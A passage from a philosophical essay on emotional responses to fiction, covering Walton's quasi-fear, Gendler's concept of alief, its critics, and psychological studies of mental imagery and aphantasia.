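Scarantino points out that this last concession is awkward for Walton. If quasi-fear can be an emotion without moving anyone to act, it isn't clear why ordinary fear must always do so. Stacie Friend makes a related objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Emotions vary in how they feel, how they affect the body, what they motivate and how they evaluate their objects, and she finds no sharp division between responses to fiction and responses to real life in any of these respects. Some feelings about fiction motivate people, while some feelings about real things, such as admiration, may not.

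On Walton's view, Charles's fear of the slime on the screen is part of the game, so it isn't leakage. But Walton can accept that the film has some effects outside the game. Charles's heart really is pounding, and Walton allowed that the film might also make him afraid of real things, such as having a heart attack from the excitement, or of creatures like the slime that might exist somewhere. If Charles hesitates before turning on the tap that night because he fears what might be in the drains, the fiction has leaked even by Walton's standards.

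### Fear without belief

Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll accept that Charles is really afraid but deny that fear requires belief. A person can entertain a thought without believing it, and they hold that a vivid thought is enough to frighten someone. The film makes Charles think of a slime coming at him, and that thought frightens him.

Ordinary life offers plenty of support for this. A man who imagines forgetting his speech at his brother's wedding may blush in an empty kitchen, even if he is confident he will remember it. Ed Armitage argues this way against Walton in the 2026 issue. As Sacco and colleagues summarize him, he compares our feelings about fiction with our feelings when we imagine a future event without believing it will happen. If the man's embarrassment is real, Charles's fear may be real too.

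Critics have asked what Charles is afraid of. It can't be the thought, since a thought won't hurt him. *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination* reports Lamarque's answer that Charles fears "the imagined slime" but doesn't literally fear the slime. It isn't clear what Lamarque is denying, because for someone watching a film, fearing the slime may simply be fearing the imagined slime.

Scarantino's comparison with perception makes this less puzzling. Someone who sees a lion is afraid of the lion, not her visual impression of it, although she might not be afraid without the impression. Similarly, the thought may explain Charles's fear without being what he fears.

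Other theories of emotion don't even require a thought. William James and his successors hold that an emotion consists of felt changes in the body, or of perceptions of such changes. Charles's body is changing, so on this account his fear is real whether or not the slime exists.

If a thought is enough to cause fear, it is harder to say whether Charles's fear is leakage, because vivid thoughts also frighten people who aren't watching a film or playing a game. Bourchier and Davis's box experiment raised the same difficulty, since pictures of animals affected the children much as imagined animals did. If vivid thoughts generally frighten people, a vivid film should frighten Charles even if quarantine is working properly. But a fear that depends on attending to a thought should fade when the person stops attending to it. If Charles is still jumpy on the walk home, his fear needs a further explanation,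 and leakage is a natural one.

### Feelings that planning needs

In 2005, Gendler and Kovakovich argued that emotions about fiction are both real and rational. They drew on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients whose brain damage had left their intelligence largely intact but dulled their emotional responses to the outcomes they were considering. These patients often made very bad decisions. Gendler and Kovakovich took this to suggest that people need to feel something about outcomes that aren't real to choose well.

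Suppose a woman who has been drinking considers driving home. She imagines hitting a cyclist, feels sick at the thought and calls a taxi. The accident never happens, and she never believed that it had happened or would. If she could feel sick only about an accident she believed in, the feeling would have come too late to help her. Her ability to feel something about unreal events is therefore part of what makes her good at planning, and readers use the same ability when they pity Anna Karenina.

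This is a good defense of having the capacity, but it may not justify every use of it. A smoke alarm is worth having even if it sometimes goes off over burnt toast, but those alarms are still false. The imagined cyclist is relevant to what the driver should do next, whereas the slime is irrelevant to any decision Charles will ever face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as debatable whether emotions about fiction help with planning as other emotions do.

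A defender of Gendler and Kovakovich could reply that many stories do bear on life, since a reader may one day face a choice similar to Anna's, but this reply is less helpful for the slime. It seems safer to say that a feeling can be harmless and free of confusion without being useful every time, and Charles's fear doesn't mislead him about anything.

If Gendler and Kovakovich are right, imagination is supposed to affect the emotions, so Charles's fear is not a failure of quarantine. Quarantine only has to keep what he imagines from affecting his beliefs and actions. The driver's case complicates this a little, because imagining an accident changes what she does. But it does so through her judgment that such an accident could really happen, which makes it more like export than contagion. Charles's fear could guide his actions in the same way only if he made the absurd judgment that a slime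 might really attack him.

### Doubts about the paradox itself

Many philosophers now think the paradox rests on a mistake. It appeared when the leading theories held that an emotion consists at least partly of a belief. Without that assumption, we have much less reason to accept that real emotions require believing in their objects. Frances's fear of Fido doesn't quite refute this requirement, because she believes that Fido exists and only lacks the belief that he is dangerous. The man who blushes at the thought of forgetting his speech, though he doesn't expect to forget it, is a better counterexample.

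Katherine Tullmann and Wesley Buckwalter argued in 2014 that the paradox depends on an ambiguity in the word "exist". When we say that Anna Karenina does not exist, we mean that no flesh-and-blood woman of that name did what the novel describes. But an emotion may only need its object to exist in the sense that there is a character to think about. Once each claim uses the word in a clear sense, the contradiction may disappear. Bunce and Harris's four-year-olds had a similar problem with the word "real" when they answered questions about Bob the Builder.

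In 2016, Florian Cova and Fabrice Teroni defended the paradox against this kind of dismissal, arguing that it comes from everyday observation and doesn't depend on any theory of emotion. People who feel sorry for a sick child after reading an online appeal will stop, or at least think they should, when they learn that the child doesn't exist. Friend and Grzankowski likewise deny that Radford held the belief theory of emotion.

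The doubters seem right that no strict contradiction remains, since people have many feelings about things they merely imagine. But we still need to explain Cova and Teroni's observation that we stop pitying the sick child when we find out she is invented, yet continue to pity Anna even though we know she is too.

### Different standards for fiction and life

Jonathan Gilmore's *Apt Imaginings* (2020) explains such differences by arguing that the emotions people feel about fiction are much like those they feel about life, but that different standards determine whether they are fitting. It can be right to feel something about a character or event in a story that it would be wrong to feel about a real counterpart. For example, viewers of *The Sopranos* often sympathize with Tony Soprano, a violent mobster. On Gilmore's view, this need not be a mistake, even if sympathy for a real mobster like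 him would be. Radford assumed that one standard applies to both fiction and life, and concluded that audiences fail it. If Gilmore is right, that standard doesn't apply to their feelings about fiction.

Emotions about fiction can still be wrong by the standard that applies to them. Friend and Grzankowski give the example of a reader who is delighted by Anna's fate. The reader's delight is inappropriate because of what happens in the novel, even though nobody has really suffered.

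Friend and Grzankowski ask how fiction could suspend the ordinary standard that fear is correct only if there is danger and pity only if someone has suffered. They first consider a comparison with the theater, where an actor who speaks her lines asserts nothing, whatever she intends, because the play cancels the usual commitments of speech. But fiction does not cancel the standards for emotion so completely. A reader of Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's novel *Half of a Yellow Sun* may come to pity the real victims of the Nigerian civil war, and her pity is correct only because they really suffered.

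They therefore propose that the ordinary standard stops applying only while an emotion remains compartmentalized, meaning contained within the imagining. They prefer this word to "quarantine" because quarantine suggests a sealed area, and they think the boundary is more like a membrane that lets some things through in both directions. They acknowledge that Gendler never took quarantine to be absolute.

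Suppose someone imagines the former German chancellor Angela Merkel happily torturing small animals. Despising her is apt within the imagined scenario, but a voter who refused to support Merkel on that basis would be blaming a real person for an imagined crime. Similarly, imagining that her partner is unfaithful gives a woman no grounds for being cold to him at dinner.

This gives a workable way to tell leakage from harmless feeling about fiction. Charles's fear is aimed at the slime, which doesn't exist. The woman's anger is contagion because it begins with an imagined affair and ends up aimed at an actual man, without her judging that he has done something wrong. The reader of Adichie's novel also carries a feeling out of the book, but if she does so because she has learned that the war happened, she is exporting it.

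Feelings about a character are harder to confine to the fiction when the character stands for a real group. Dickens invites readers of *Oliver Twist* to fear and despise Fagin, whom he drew from antisemitic stereotypes. Friend and Grzankowski raise the worry that their account might excuse such responses as long as readers confine them to the fiction. A reader may sincerely think that she despises only Fagin, but because the portrait generalizes about Jews, she may have trouble telling whether her contempt extends to real Jews.

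### Why Charles stays in his seat

Whatever we call Charles's fear, a film can easily cause it but will almost never make him run. One common explanation is that imagining affects the emotions but not the processes that produce action. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, for example, propose that an audience's states resemble beliefs but are offline, meaning that they don't cause the behavior real beliefs would. This may be correct, but it comes close to restating what we wanted to explain.

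It also has trouble with children's games. Kind (2013), in *The Heterogeneity of the Imagination*, compares Dennis, who is overcome by sadness when a character dies in a Harry Potter novel, with Christopher, who is pretending to be a Jedi knight and swings a branch at his brother. Philosophers appeal to imagination to explain both cases, but only Christopher acts. Kind doubts that a single mental activity can explain everything philosophers have used imagination to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imagination reports a later version of her argument about theories that posit imaginary desires. Such desires would have to be connected to action to explain Christopher's game, but disconnected from it to explain Dennis's sadness.

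The difference may arise partly because the activities require different behavior. Christopher plays his game by swinging branches, whereas people follow a novel or film mostly by sitting still and paying attention. If Charles ran out of the cinema, he would miss the rest of the film.

Derek Matravers suggests that the difference between fiction and nonfiction matters less here than it seems. According to Sacco and colleagues, he distinguishes facing a thing in person from facing a representation of it, whether factual or fictional. Someone who watches a documentary about wolves believes the wolves exist and doesn't run from them either. So Charles staying in his seat is poor evidence that he has an emotion reserved for fiction. But the comparison has limits, because a viewer moved by a documentary about a famine can later send money to the victims, which is impossible if the famine is invented.

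Scarantino argues, against Walton, that Charles is motivated to escape. He distinguishes motivation from regulation, the process that selects which motivations a person acts on. Being motivated to do something means having it as a goal, preparing for it in mind and body, and working toward it if circumstances allow. A hungry dog will stop looking for food when it meets a bear, because survival takes priority, but we wouldn't infer that it had never been motivated to eat. According to Scarantino, Charles's tense muscles and racing pulse prepare him to escape, much as a dog's salivation prepares it to eat.

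Charles stays because he knows he is safe and because other motives are stronger. He may enjoy the excitement, want to know how the film ends, or not want to look like a coward in front of his date. Nobody concludes that Aaron isn't afraid of flying just because he doesn't storm the cockpit to demand that the plane turn back. Viewers do sometimes act on their fear by covering their eyes or ears, and a few leave.

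Walton answered that viewers who leave might be avoiding the picture, or an experience they expect to be unpleasant, rather than the slime. Scarantino replies that Charles is already having the unpleasant experience, and that wanting to end it is part of how fear motivates people. Walton still has a point, because covering one's eyes makes sense as a way to stop feeling afraid but would be a poor defense against an actual slime.

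The bodily evidence is also less decisive than Scarantino suggests. A pounding heart would help Charles run, but excitement also makes hearts pound, and he is probably excited too. People's reports of how strongly they feel about fiction do not always match bodily measurements, and *Lost in Intensity* asks whether such evidence could settle the debate about quasi-emotions.

Still, Scarantino's distinction helps explain why fiction produces real feeling more readily than real action. A person can quickly evaluate something as dangerous without believing that it is, as Aaron does on the plane, and that is enough to frighten them. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) offers a similar explanation in terms of alief, an automatic state that readies Charles to flee while he believes he is safe. Running from the cinema would be a deliberate act, and before deciding to do it, Charles can use what he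 knows, including that the slime doesn't exist and that running wouldn't take him any farther from it.

If this is right, Charles's fear may make him readier to act, but he then regulates the fear and doesn't act. That would also fit the box experiments. Paul Harris, who led them, has argued that the emotions young children get from imagining something tend to overwhelm them even when they know it is unreal, while older children and adults can usually regulate such emotions. A four-year-old at the monster's box has less control over her fear than Charles has over his, and she gives up almost nothing by acting on it and picking up the stick, whereas Charles would have to give up the film.

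## The glass walkway, the mislabeled sugar and the idea of alief

Charles cringes at a slime he knows isn't there, and people react in much the same way when no fiction is involved. The Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped walkway with a glass floor, opened at the Grand Canyon in March 2007. It extends 70 feet from the rim, and visitors can look down through the floor at a drop of thousands of feet. Gendler opens *Alief and Belief* with a newspaper report of a woman who clutched the glass side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, afraid to move toward the middle. She presumably believed the walkway would hold, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it.

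Gendler's next case comes from the psychologist Paul Rozin. His subjects ate a square piece of good chocolate fudge and then received two more pieces, one shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog feces. They knew that the ingredients were identical but were strikingly reluctant to eat the feces-shaped one. In other studies, people balked at soup from a brand-new bedpan and at juice with a sterilized dead cockroach stirred into it. They also threw darts less accurately at pictures of people they liked than at neutral faces.

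Nobody in these cases is pretending. If people can stay uneasy about something they know is harmless even without pretense, then Charles's unease may not come from a fault in how we pretend.

### The three parts of an alief

According to Gendler, the woman on the Skywalk believes she is safe but also has an alief. Gendler defines a typical alief as a mental state with associatively linked content that is representational, affective and behavioral. Something in the person's surroundings or mind activates it, whether or not the person is aware of this. "Associatively linked" means that the parts tend to occur together because experience or evolution has connected them.

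On the Skywalk, the representational part of the alief is the look of a cliff edge, the affective part is fear, and the behavioral part is the muscles getting ready to pull back. Gendler phrases this as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!", though the visitor doesn't have to think those words. An alief only readies a movement, so a visitor can have this one and still walk to the middle. Someone who steps onto a wooden porch also has aliefs, but they agree with her beliefs, so we don't need them to explain what she does.

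People can't choose what they alieve the way they can choose what they imagine. A visitor can imagine that the Skywalk is a country lane, but her fear depends on associations formed by her own past and her ancestors' past. She can still manipulate her aliefs indirectly. Someone who sets her watch five minutes fast may feel a jolt of urgency when she looks at it, even though she knows it is fast. She could hardly make herself believe the wrong time this way unless she forgot that she had changed the watch.

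### Why the visitor is not deceived, doubtful or forgetful

The woman on the Skywalk isn't trying to mislead anyone, as a poker player might be when she acts as if her winning hand were a bad one. She hasn't deceived herself either, as a mother might if she couldn't face her child having committed a crime. Such a mother would resist admitting what she believes, whereas the woman on the Skywalk will readily tell anyone who asks that the walkway is safe.

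Doubt is harder to rule out, because even a tiny chance of falling thousands of feet is worth worrying about. Gendler replies that people who take a small risk feel relieved when nothing bad happens, but Charles doesn't leave the cinema relieved that the slime stayed on the screen. The fudge is probably better evidence against this explanation than the Skywalk, since the subjects had just eaten a piece without harm.

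The philosopher H. H. Price earlier described a similar state, which he called half-belief. A man who usually steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder will walk under it without a qualm if he is about to miss his train. Gendler doubts that an urgent reason would remove the fear of a glass bridge in the same way. She imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that she is completely certain the bridge will hold. She thinks she would cross, but would still hesitate and shudder.

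Gendler uses a story about herself to argue that people can act this way without forgetting the facts. She flew to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While she was thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she was searching her bag for it so that she could put the money away. She insists that she had the fact clearly in mind at the time. A skeptic might suspect that her attention had slipped for a second, but that is less plausible for the Skywalk, because a visitor who forgot that the floor was solid would react much more strongly than by hesitating.

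### Sugar from a bottle marked "not poison"

Gendler also has to show that aliefs aren't just imaginings. She relies mainly on two experiments by Rozin and his colleagues. In the first, from 1986, subjects watched someone pour sugar into two bottles. They then chose for themselves which bottle to label as sugar and which to label as sodium cyanide, a poison. They were reluctant to consume sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide. Rozin reported that they "knew this response was foolish, but felt the reluctance anyway".

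Imagination could explain this result. Reading "sodium cyanide" on a label can lead people to imagine that the bottle contains poison, and imagining this might put them off.

In a follow-up four years later, the experimenter opened a container of cane sugar in front of the subject, said that she was pouring sugar, and filled two empty bottles about a quarter full. One label now read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Subjects again chose which bottle got which label. The experimenter then put out two cups of unsweetened Kool-Aid and added half a spoonful of sugar to each from a different bottle, using a new spoon each time. Subjects were quite reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not poison" sugar, though somewhat less so than in the first study.

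Gendler's argument depends on the idea of acceptance, which she takes from David Velleman. To accept something is to regard it as true in some way. Someone who believes there is tea in the pot accepts that there is, and so does a child who pretends there is, though only for the purposes of the game. In the follow-up, no participant believed that the bottle contained cyanide, and the label told them to imagine that it didn't. They seem to have reacted to the word "cyanide" and the skull without accepting, even in imagination, that there was any cyanide. Gendler concludes that alief doesn't require acceptance and, since imagining does, that alief isn't a kind of imagining.

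Gendler also argues more generally that an association can depend on the words themselves as well as on their meaning. A subject may know that "not poison" and "safe to consume" mean the same thing, but only the first will make her think of poison. Gendler calls this feature of alief hyperopacity. She claims that imagination lacks it, because if someone clearly recognizes that two descriptions mean the same thing, she imagines both by imagining either one.

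The subjects had little reason to be suspicious of a label reading "not poison", even though nobody would bother to put one on ordinary sugar. They had seen where the sugar came from and had chosen the bottle themselves.

A bigger problem is that people who read "not poison" may briefly picture poison. Gendler finds it far-fetched that an image would still make someone hesitate after she has rejected it. This seems less far-fetched if Rivadulla-Duró is right that associative memory responds to mental images as it does to things we see. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that people can react to poison without accepting that it is there, but weaker evidence that they can do so without picturing it. As with the monster's box, subjects also lost nothing by avoiding the cup, so their reluctance may have been slight.

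### What alief explains about Charles

Gendler interprets Charles's fear in the same way. Charles believes that he is sitting safely in front of a screen, but he alieves something like "Dangerous two-eyed creature heading towards me!" Seeing the slime fix its two eyes on him and pick up speed frightens him and readies him to flee. Neither reaction depends on his thinking that the slime exists, so knowing that it isn't real doesn't calm him.

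Walton attributed the pounding of Charles's heart to Charles's knowledge of what happens in the game. If Gendler is right, the image could make his heart pound even if he had no idea what was going on in the film. Her account does not settle whether his state counts as fear.

Alief is better at explaining why Charles flinches than why he feels dread. Suppose that, in a quiet scene, a girl walks toward a closed cellar door. The door frightens Charles only because he has followed the story and knows what is behind it. Similarly, readers of Anna Karenina see only print, and they pity her only if they understand what is happening to her. Gendler can partly account for this, because she allows thoughts as well as sights to activate an alief. But in these cases people have to imagine the story first, and alief at most explains how imagining it affects them.

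### What knowing that it is pretense can block

Leslie's quotation marks can contain anything a person accepts as part of the game. But if a thing's appearance alone triggers a response before the person has accepted anything, there is no pretend premise to put in quotation marks. Knowing that the slime is pretend can't block the response, which never depended on the person believing the slime was real.

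If this is how Charles's flinch comes about, it only looks like leakage, because its cause is a moving image that is really on the screen, not something he has imagined. One could test this by showing the same few seconds of film to people who don't know the story and haven't been asked to imagine anything. If they flinch as much as Charles does, we have no reason to blame his flinch on the fiction. Bourchier and Davis made a roughly similar comparison with their pictures of animals.

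The same reasoning doesn't apply to every response. The wary child in the monster experiments saw only an ordinary box, so her unease had to come from what she had imagined. Gendler now regards the cases she once called imaginative contagion as a special case of an alief-like phenomenon. These cases are still leakage, because the imagined content causes the response, but the person need not have confused the imagined with the real.

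Gendler goes further and suggests that nearly everything we represent, even what we reject as false, influences our behavior. Only inhibition, deliberate or habitual, gives the representations we accept a special role in guiding what we do. On this view, quarantine would mostly mean holding back responses that have already begun.

She bases this on research into social priming, which is weaker evidence than the Skywalk. In one experiment, the psychologist John Bargh and his colleagues had people make sentences from scrambled words, some associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". These people then walked to the elevator more slowly than people who had seen neutral words. Gendler thought hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon beyond reasonable doubt. But in 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with automatic timing and found no effect.

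The more modest claim, that knowledge cannot prevent some automatic responses, doesn't depend on this research. The claim suggests that someone who wants to stop such a response should change what she sees or what she is used to. Gendler suspects that if she were crossing a glass bridge just to catch a train, she would have to close her eyes, which would remove the alief's trigger. Someone who crosses every day may stop hesitating because she forms new associations. The children who played with a rubber tarantula before a scary film may have become less afraid in the same way.

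### Critics who would do without alief

Most of Gendler's critics agree that visitors tremble on the Skywalk while believing it is safe, but they deny that we need a new kind of mental state to explain this. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argued in 2012 that her cases don't share a single explanation. They would replace alief with a variety of states, including belief, desire, imagination and perception. On this approach, seeing the drop and perhaps picturing a fall might be enough to explain the trembling. For a few of the cases, they also allow representations that belong to a subsystem of the mind rather than to the whole person. They also reject the argument from hyperopacity.

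Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, also asks what Gendler gains by bundling the three parts. On the Skywalk, the sight of the drop seems to cause anxiety, which then makes the visitor hesitate. If so, the parts and how they interact might be enough to explain her hesitation. Nagel replies on Gendler's behalf that the bundle could still be worth naming if it worked in a distinctive way. She finds two features that might make it distinctive. Alief isn't subject to a standard of accuracy, as belief is, and it can lead to behavior without a desire.

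Nagel has doubts about both. Perhaps the visitor does act on a desire for self-preservation, one so strong and inflexible that even apparent danger triggers it. Her weaker desire for a fun walk can't easily outweigh it. This would explain her hesitation without a state that bypasses desire. But something must still make the desire respond to a danger the visitor doesn't believe in, so Gendler would keep much of what she wanted from alief.

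Nagel also points out that automatic responses sometimes adapt well to the world. In a gambling experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, players drew cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. Before they could say what was wrong with the losing decks, the players began to avoid them and to sweat slightly before drawing from them, though other researchers dispute how little the players knew at that stage. In a 2006 study, Olson and Fazio repeatedly showed white Americans pictures of Black people alongside positive words and images, hidden among unrelated material. This removed an automatic racial bias, and the effect was still present two days later, but the participants' stated attitudes didn't change. Experience can therefore change a person's automatic responses without changing their opinions, and someone who examined only those opinions would miss the change.

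In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2013) presents Gendler with a dilemma about what an alief contains. If it contains a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as "that is cyanide", then it looks much like a belief, since beliefs also come with feelings and a readiness to act. Someone who believes there is a tiger in her bed will be frightened and ready to run. If it contains only a string of associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger and avoidance, Mandelbaum asks why Rozin's subjects would avoid the bottle rather than anything else in the room. He thinks only a structured thought about that bottle could explain it.

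Gendler's defenders could answer that perception directs the response. When a ball flies at someone's head, she ducks away from that ball, and it isn't obvious that she must first form a thought about it. Mandelbaum argues that adding a picture of the bottle to the string of ideas would only lengthen it. Others have since proposed a compromise in which aliefs have a simpler, partly structured kind of propositional content.

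Mandelbaum also argues that people draw inferences from these supposed aliefs. He cites a study by Newman and colleagues which found that people will pay extra for clothing that a celebrity they admire has worn, but much less if someone has washed it since. Mandelbaum infers that people unconsciously believe the cloth contains something of the celebrity, though they don't consciously think so, and conclude that washing removes it. An association couldn't serve as a premise in such reasoning.

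But Rozin's subjects also hesitated to wear a shirt that someone they disliked had worn, even after it had been washed. If they were unconsciously reasoning about what washing removes, they should have accepted this shirt too. Washing may weaken both effects without removing either, so the findings don't strictly conflict, but together they make the reasoning look less consistent than Mandelbaum's argument suggests.

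Mandelbaum would replace alief with ordinary beliefs that are unconscious, were not acquired for good reasons, and contradict what people consciously believe. Applied to the cinema, this would mean that Charles unconsciously believes a slime is coming, so the film has affected his beliefs. Walton stipulated otherwise, but a stipulation about an invented viewer can't show what real viewers unconsciously believe. Mandelbaum allows that alief could be a distinct state if some states turn out to have propositional content but change only through something like habit, not in response to evidence.

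Jack Kwong, another critic of alief, argued in 2012 that people who behave in these ways are drawing inferences from several beliefs they hold. On the Skywalk, these might include the belief that glass sometimes breaks. It is harder to see which beliefs could make someone refuse fudge she has just enjoyed. In *Believe It or Not*, Thompson (2016) warns that the reasons for adding alief to our list of mental states would justify adding many more. He would instead rely on existing philosophical distinctions, such as those between beliefs a person has brought to mind or put into words and beliefs she holds only implicitly. He would also use states that help produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves.

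Glüer and Wikforss object that if what guides behavior is different enough from belief, neither the behavior nor our explanation of it is recognizably intentional. They would therefore explain action with a fuller account of belief that includes its role in reasoning. Their objection is serious if, as Gendler thinks, alief governs much of what we do from moment to moment. It matters less for Charles's flinch, since few people would call a flinch an intentional action.

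### When a reaction amounts to belief

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, keeps alief but applies it to fewer cases. She argues that the function of belief is to track how things are and, together with desire, to guide action. Alief speeds up reactions by readying the body, and the person's beliefs then determine whether she acts on those reactions. To tell whether a reaction comes from alief or belief, Albahari asks how the person would typically act and feel if she really believed what the reaction suggests.

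By this test, the visitor who trembles but walks on does not believe that the floor might give way. If visitors like her did believe it, they would be terrified and try to get off, and the Skywalk could not stay in business. Albahari says the same of a moviegoer who startles at a shark but stays in his seat. Like Walton, she allows that a viewer who leaves may only be escaping an unpleasant feeling. But someone with a phobia of heights may sincerely say that the Skywalk is safe and yet feel and act exactly as if it weren't. Albahari concludes that this person has contradictory beliefs, which makes Mandelbaum's explanation closer to the truth in this case.

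This test is helpful when a person has something to lose by acting on a reaction. We learn more from a viewer who runs out of a film in terror after looking forward to it all week than from one who covers his eyes for a moment. The test is less helpful when a person loses nothing by acting on a reaction, as in Rozin's experiments, because a faint alief and a firm belief could then lead to the same choice.

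Research on spider phobia, which Nagel discusses, also suggests that strong reactions need not involve an extra belief. People with the phobia are as likely as others to call the fear irrational, but may refuse a treat because a spider has touched its sealed wrapper. In 2003, Peter de Jong and colleagues measured automatic associations with spiders and found no significant difference between people with and without the phobia. They concluded that both groups have an automatic negative response, which people without the phobia can override. If the same is true at the cinema, a viewer who runs out may alieve the same thing as Charles and differ from him mainly in how well he can control his response.

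## Imagined scenes and movements that change the body

Charles sees the slime on film, so his flinch may owe little to what he imagines. But if a novel about a shark makes a reader's palms sweat, her reaction must come from how she interprets the words, because she sees only print. We can then ask whether she has to picture the shark or only think about it.

People with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, help separate these possibilities. They may know what a shark looks like but see nothing when they try to picture one. In *The critical role of mental imagery in human emotion*, Wicken, Keogh and Pearson (2021) recorded skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats, while people with and without aphantasia read frightening stories. It rose in the people with ordinary imagery and stayed flat in those with aphantasia. In a second experiment, both groups looked at frightening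 pictures, and this difference did not appear.

People with aphantasia had a flat response to the stories but responded to the pictures about as strongly as other people did. If they simply sweated less or didn't frighten easily, they should have responded less to the pictures too. A photograph of a shark gives everyone the same image, whereas a reader has to produce her own, which people with aphantasia can't do. Wicken and colleagues therefore concluded that the missing images, rather than a general dullness of feeling, explain the flat response to the stories.

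They checked people's reports of having no imagery against a test called binocular rivalry, which shows each eye a different pattern so that the person sees only one at a time. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand makes most people more likely to see that one first, but it should have no such effect on someone who has no imagery.

The Neurocritic's *Traces of Fear in Aphantasia* (2020), a commentary on an early version of the study, points out several weaknesses. The 22 people with aphantasia were nearly 34 years old on average, and the 24 others were 23. This age difference is unlikely to explain the result, because it should also have affected responses to the pictures. A bigger problem is that participants read only the task instructions for comparison, not a neutral story, so the rise in skin conductance could come from reading any vivid story, frightening or not. The researchers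 also didn't ask people how afraid they felt.

### Effort or fear

The effort of forming a mental image affects the body too. Noha Abdelrahman and colleagues compared listening to stories with watching stories on video. People with ordinary imagery had a higher heart rate when they listened, but people with aphantasia had a similar heart rate in both cases. The researchers attributed the difference to the effort of producing images, which a video makes unnecessary.

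The same could be true of the shark story. Readers with ordinary imagery may have sweated partly from the effort of picturing a beach, a sea and a fin. Testing them with a neutral story, such as a detailed description of a garden, would help to settle this. If they sweated just as much, effort would be the better explanation, and we would have no reason to call the response fear.

Effort probably isn't the whole explanation, because people with aphantasia also report feeling less. They did so in Abdelrahman's study and in *The Role of Visual Imagery in Story Reading*, which had 47 people with aphantasia and 51 matched controls read the same short story. The readers with aphantasia were less absorbed and felt less sympathy for the characters, but they liked the story as much as the controls did, and the two groups had similar reading habits.

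### Fear without a picture

Wicken and colleagues' result suggests that a thought without an image does little to the body. That would be a problem for Lamarque and Carroll, who hold that a vivid thought is enough to frighten someone, unless "vivid" means that the thought comes with an image. *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction* (Monzel, Agren and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for their view.

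Researchers showed people two harmless pictures, a Christmas bauble and a banana box, and gave them an electric shock every time one particular picture appeared. An hour later, the participants followed recorded cues to imagine each object repeatedly, without further shocks. Thirty participants had aphantasia. Forty-four controls closed their eyes and imagined normally, and another 31 people stared at a bright white screen, which the researchers hoped would disrupt their imagery.

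At first, people's skin responded more strongly when they imagined the object that had been paired with shocks. The effect size was 0.70 in the controls and 0.59 in the people with aphantasia, who could respond only to the thought of the object. By the end, neither group responded more to one object than to the other. The data were about five times as likely if fear faded the same way in both groups as if it faded differently. The bright screen adds little evidence, because the people who stared at it reported images about as vivid as the controls did.

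Monzel and colleagues had planned to include only people who had clearly learned to fear the picture and had followed the instructions. Fewer people with aphantasia met the standard for learning, though the difference could be due to chance. Applying both requirements would have left only 16 people with aphantasia, so the researchers kept everyone. That was reasonable, but it makes the result less secure than if they had followed their plan.

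The two studies also differ in what people had to fear. The people who read about a shark were in no danger, but Monzel and colleagues' participants had electrodes on their arms, and the experimenters warned them before each phase that they might be shocked. A person who hears the word "bauble" in that situation has good reason to brace herself, whether or not she pictures one. So thought alone may be enough to make the body respond when the danger is possible, while an imaginary danger may also require a mental picture. Neither study tested this directly, but it fits both results. The man who blushes over a speech he hasn't given yet really does have to give it, which would also explain why he is such a convincing example.

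People with aphantasia also reported less fear than the others while receiving the shocks, though their skin responded about as much. Skin conductance is therefore a poor guide to how afraid someone feels, so the readers whose skin conductance stayed flat may have felt more than the recordings indicate.

### Labels, and frights that last

Readers of a fictional shark story might sweat more if they thought the attack had happened. To test this, a researcher has to show everyone the same material and vary only what people hear about it beforehand. Comparing a horror film with a documentary wouldn't work, because they differ in many ways besides whether they are true.

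Peng, Qu and colleagues (2013), in *Description-based reappraisal regulate the emotion induced by erotic and neutral images*, used this kind of design to study pleasure instead of fear. They showed people pleasant and neutral images after either a positive or a neutral description, and people rated the images as more pleasant after a positive one. A description can therefore change how people say they feel about a picture. But a positive description also hints at the answer the experimenter wants and suggests what to see in the picture. By contrast, "This is a film set" conveys only that nobody got hurt, without changing how the blood looks.

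If Gendler is right about alief, labeling a scene as fiction should reduce flinching only a little, because flinching depends on how things look. The label should reduce pity more, because pity depends on what the viewer thinks has happened to someone. Cova and Teroni's example of the sick child in the online appeal suggests the same.

How long a fright lasts is harder to measure. Skin conductance can be recorded only while a person is wired to a machine, so for frights that last for years researchers have to rely largely on what adults remember. Bourchier's memory of the monsters under her bed is good evidence that they terrified her, but a collection of such memories would be a poor guide to how often such fears occur or how long they last. People remember the film that kept them awake and forget dozens of others. They may also blame a shark film for a fear of deep water they would have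 had anyway. Researchers would do better to question viewers before a film and again some weeks later, and compare them with people who hadn't seen it.

A single later test could still mislead. In Monzel and colleagues' study, participants at first responded more strongly to the object that had come with shocks, but this difference had disappeared by the time they finished imagining it. An hour later, the experimenters gave them two shocks without warning and showed them the pictures again. The fear came back, then faded over the next few viewings. Those shocks were real, so the comparison with films is loose, but a viewer who goes to bed calm may likewise find that a noise in the night brings back the fear, a pattern similar to Fisher's delayed contagion.

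### Pupils that narrow to imagined light

Fear is complicated to measure, and people can talk themselves into or out of it. The pupil is simpler because it narrows in bright light and widens in the dark, and nobody can make it do so just by deciding to. In *The Eye Pupil Adjusts to Imaginary Light*, Laeng and Sulutvedt (2013) used this response to test whether imagining something bright affects the body the way seeing it does.

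In one experiment, 17 adults saw triangles in eleven shades from dark to bright. After each triangle, the screen went dark for eight seconds and then turned plain gray. While looking at the gray screen, they imagined the triangle they had just seen. The gray was always the same, but their pupils were smaller when the imagined triangle had been brighter. The correlation between the triangle's brightness and the change in pupil size was 0.80.

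To check whether the eye was still reacting to the triangle itself, Laeng and Sulutvedt ran new participants through the same sequence without asking them to imagine anything. The brightness of the triangle then made no difference. When they asked people to imagine the triangles, the difference returned, though it was smaller than when people were looking at them.

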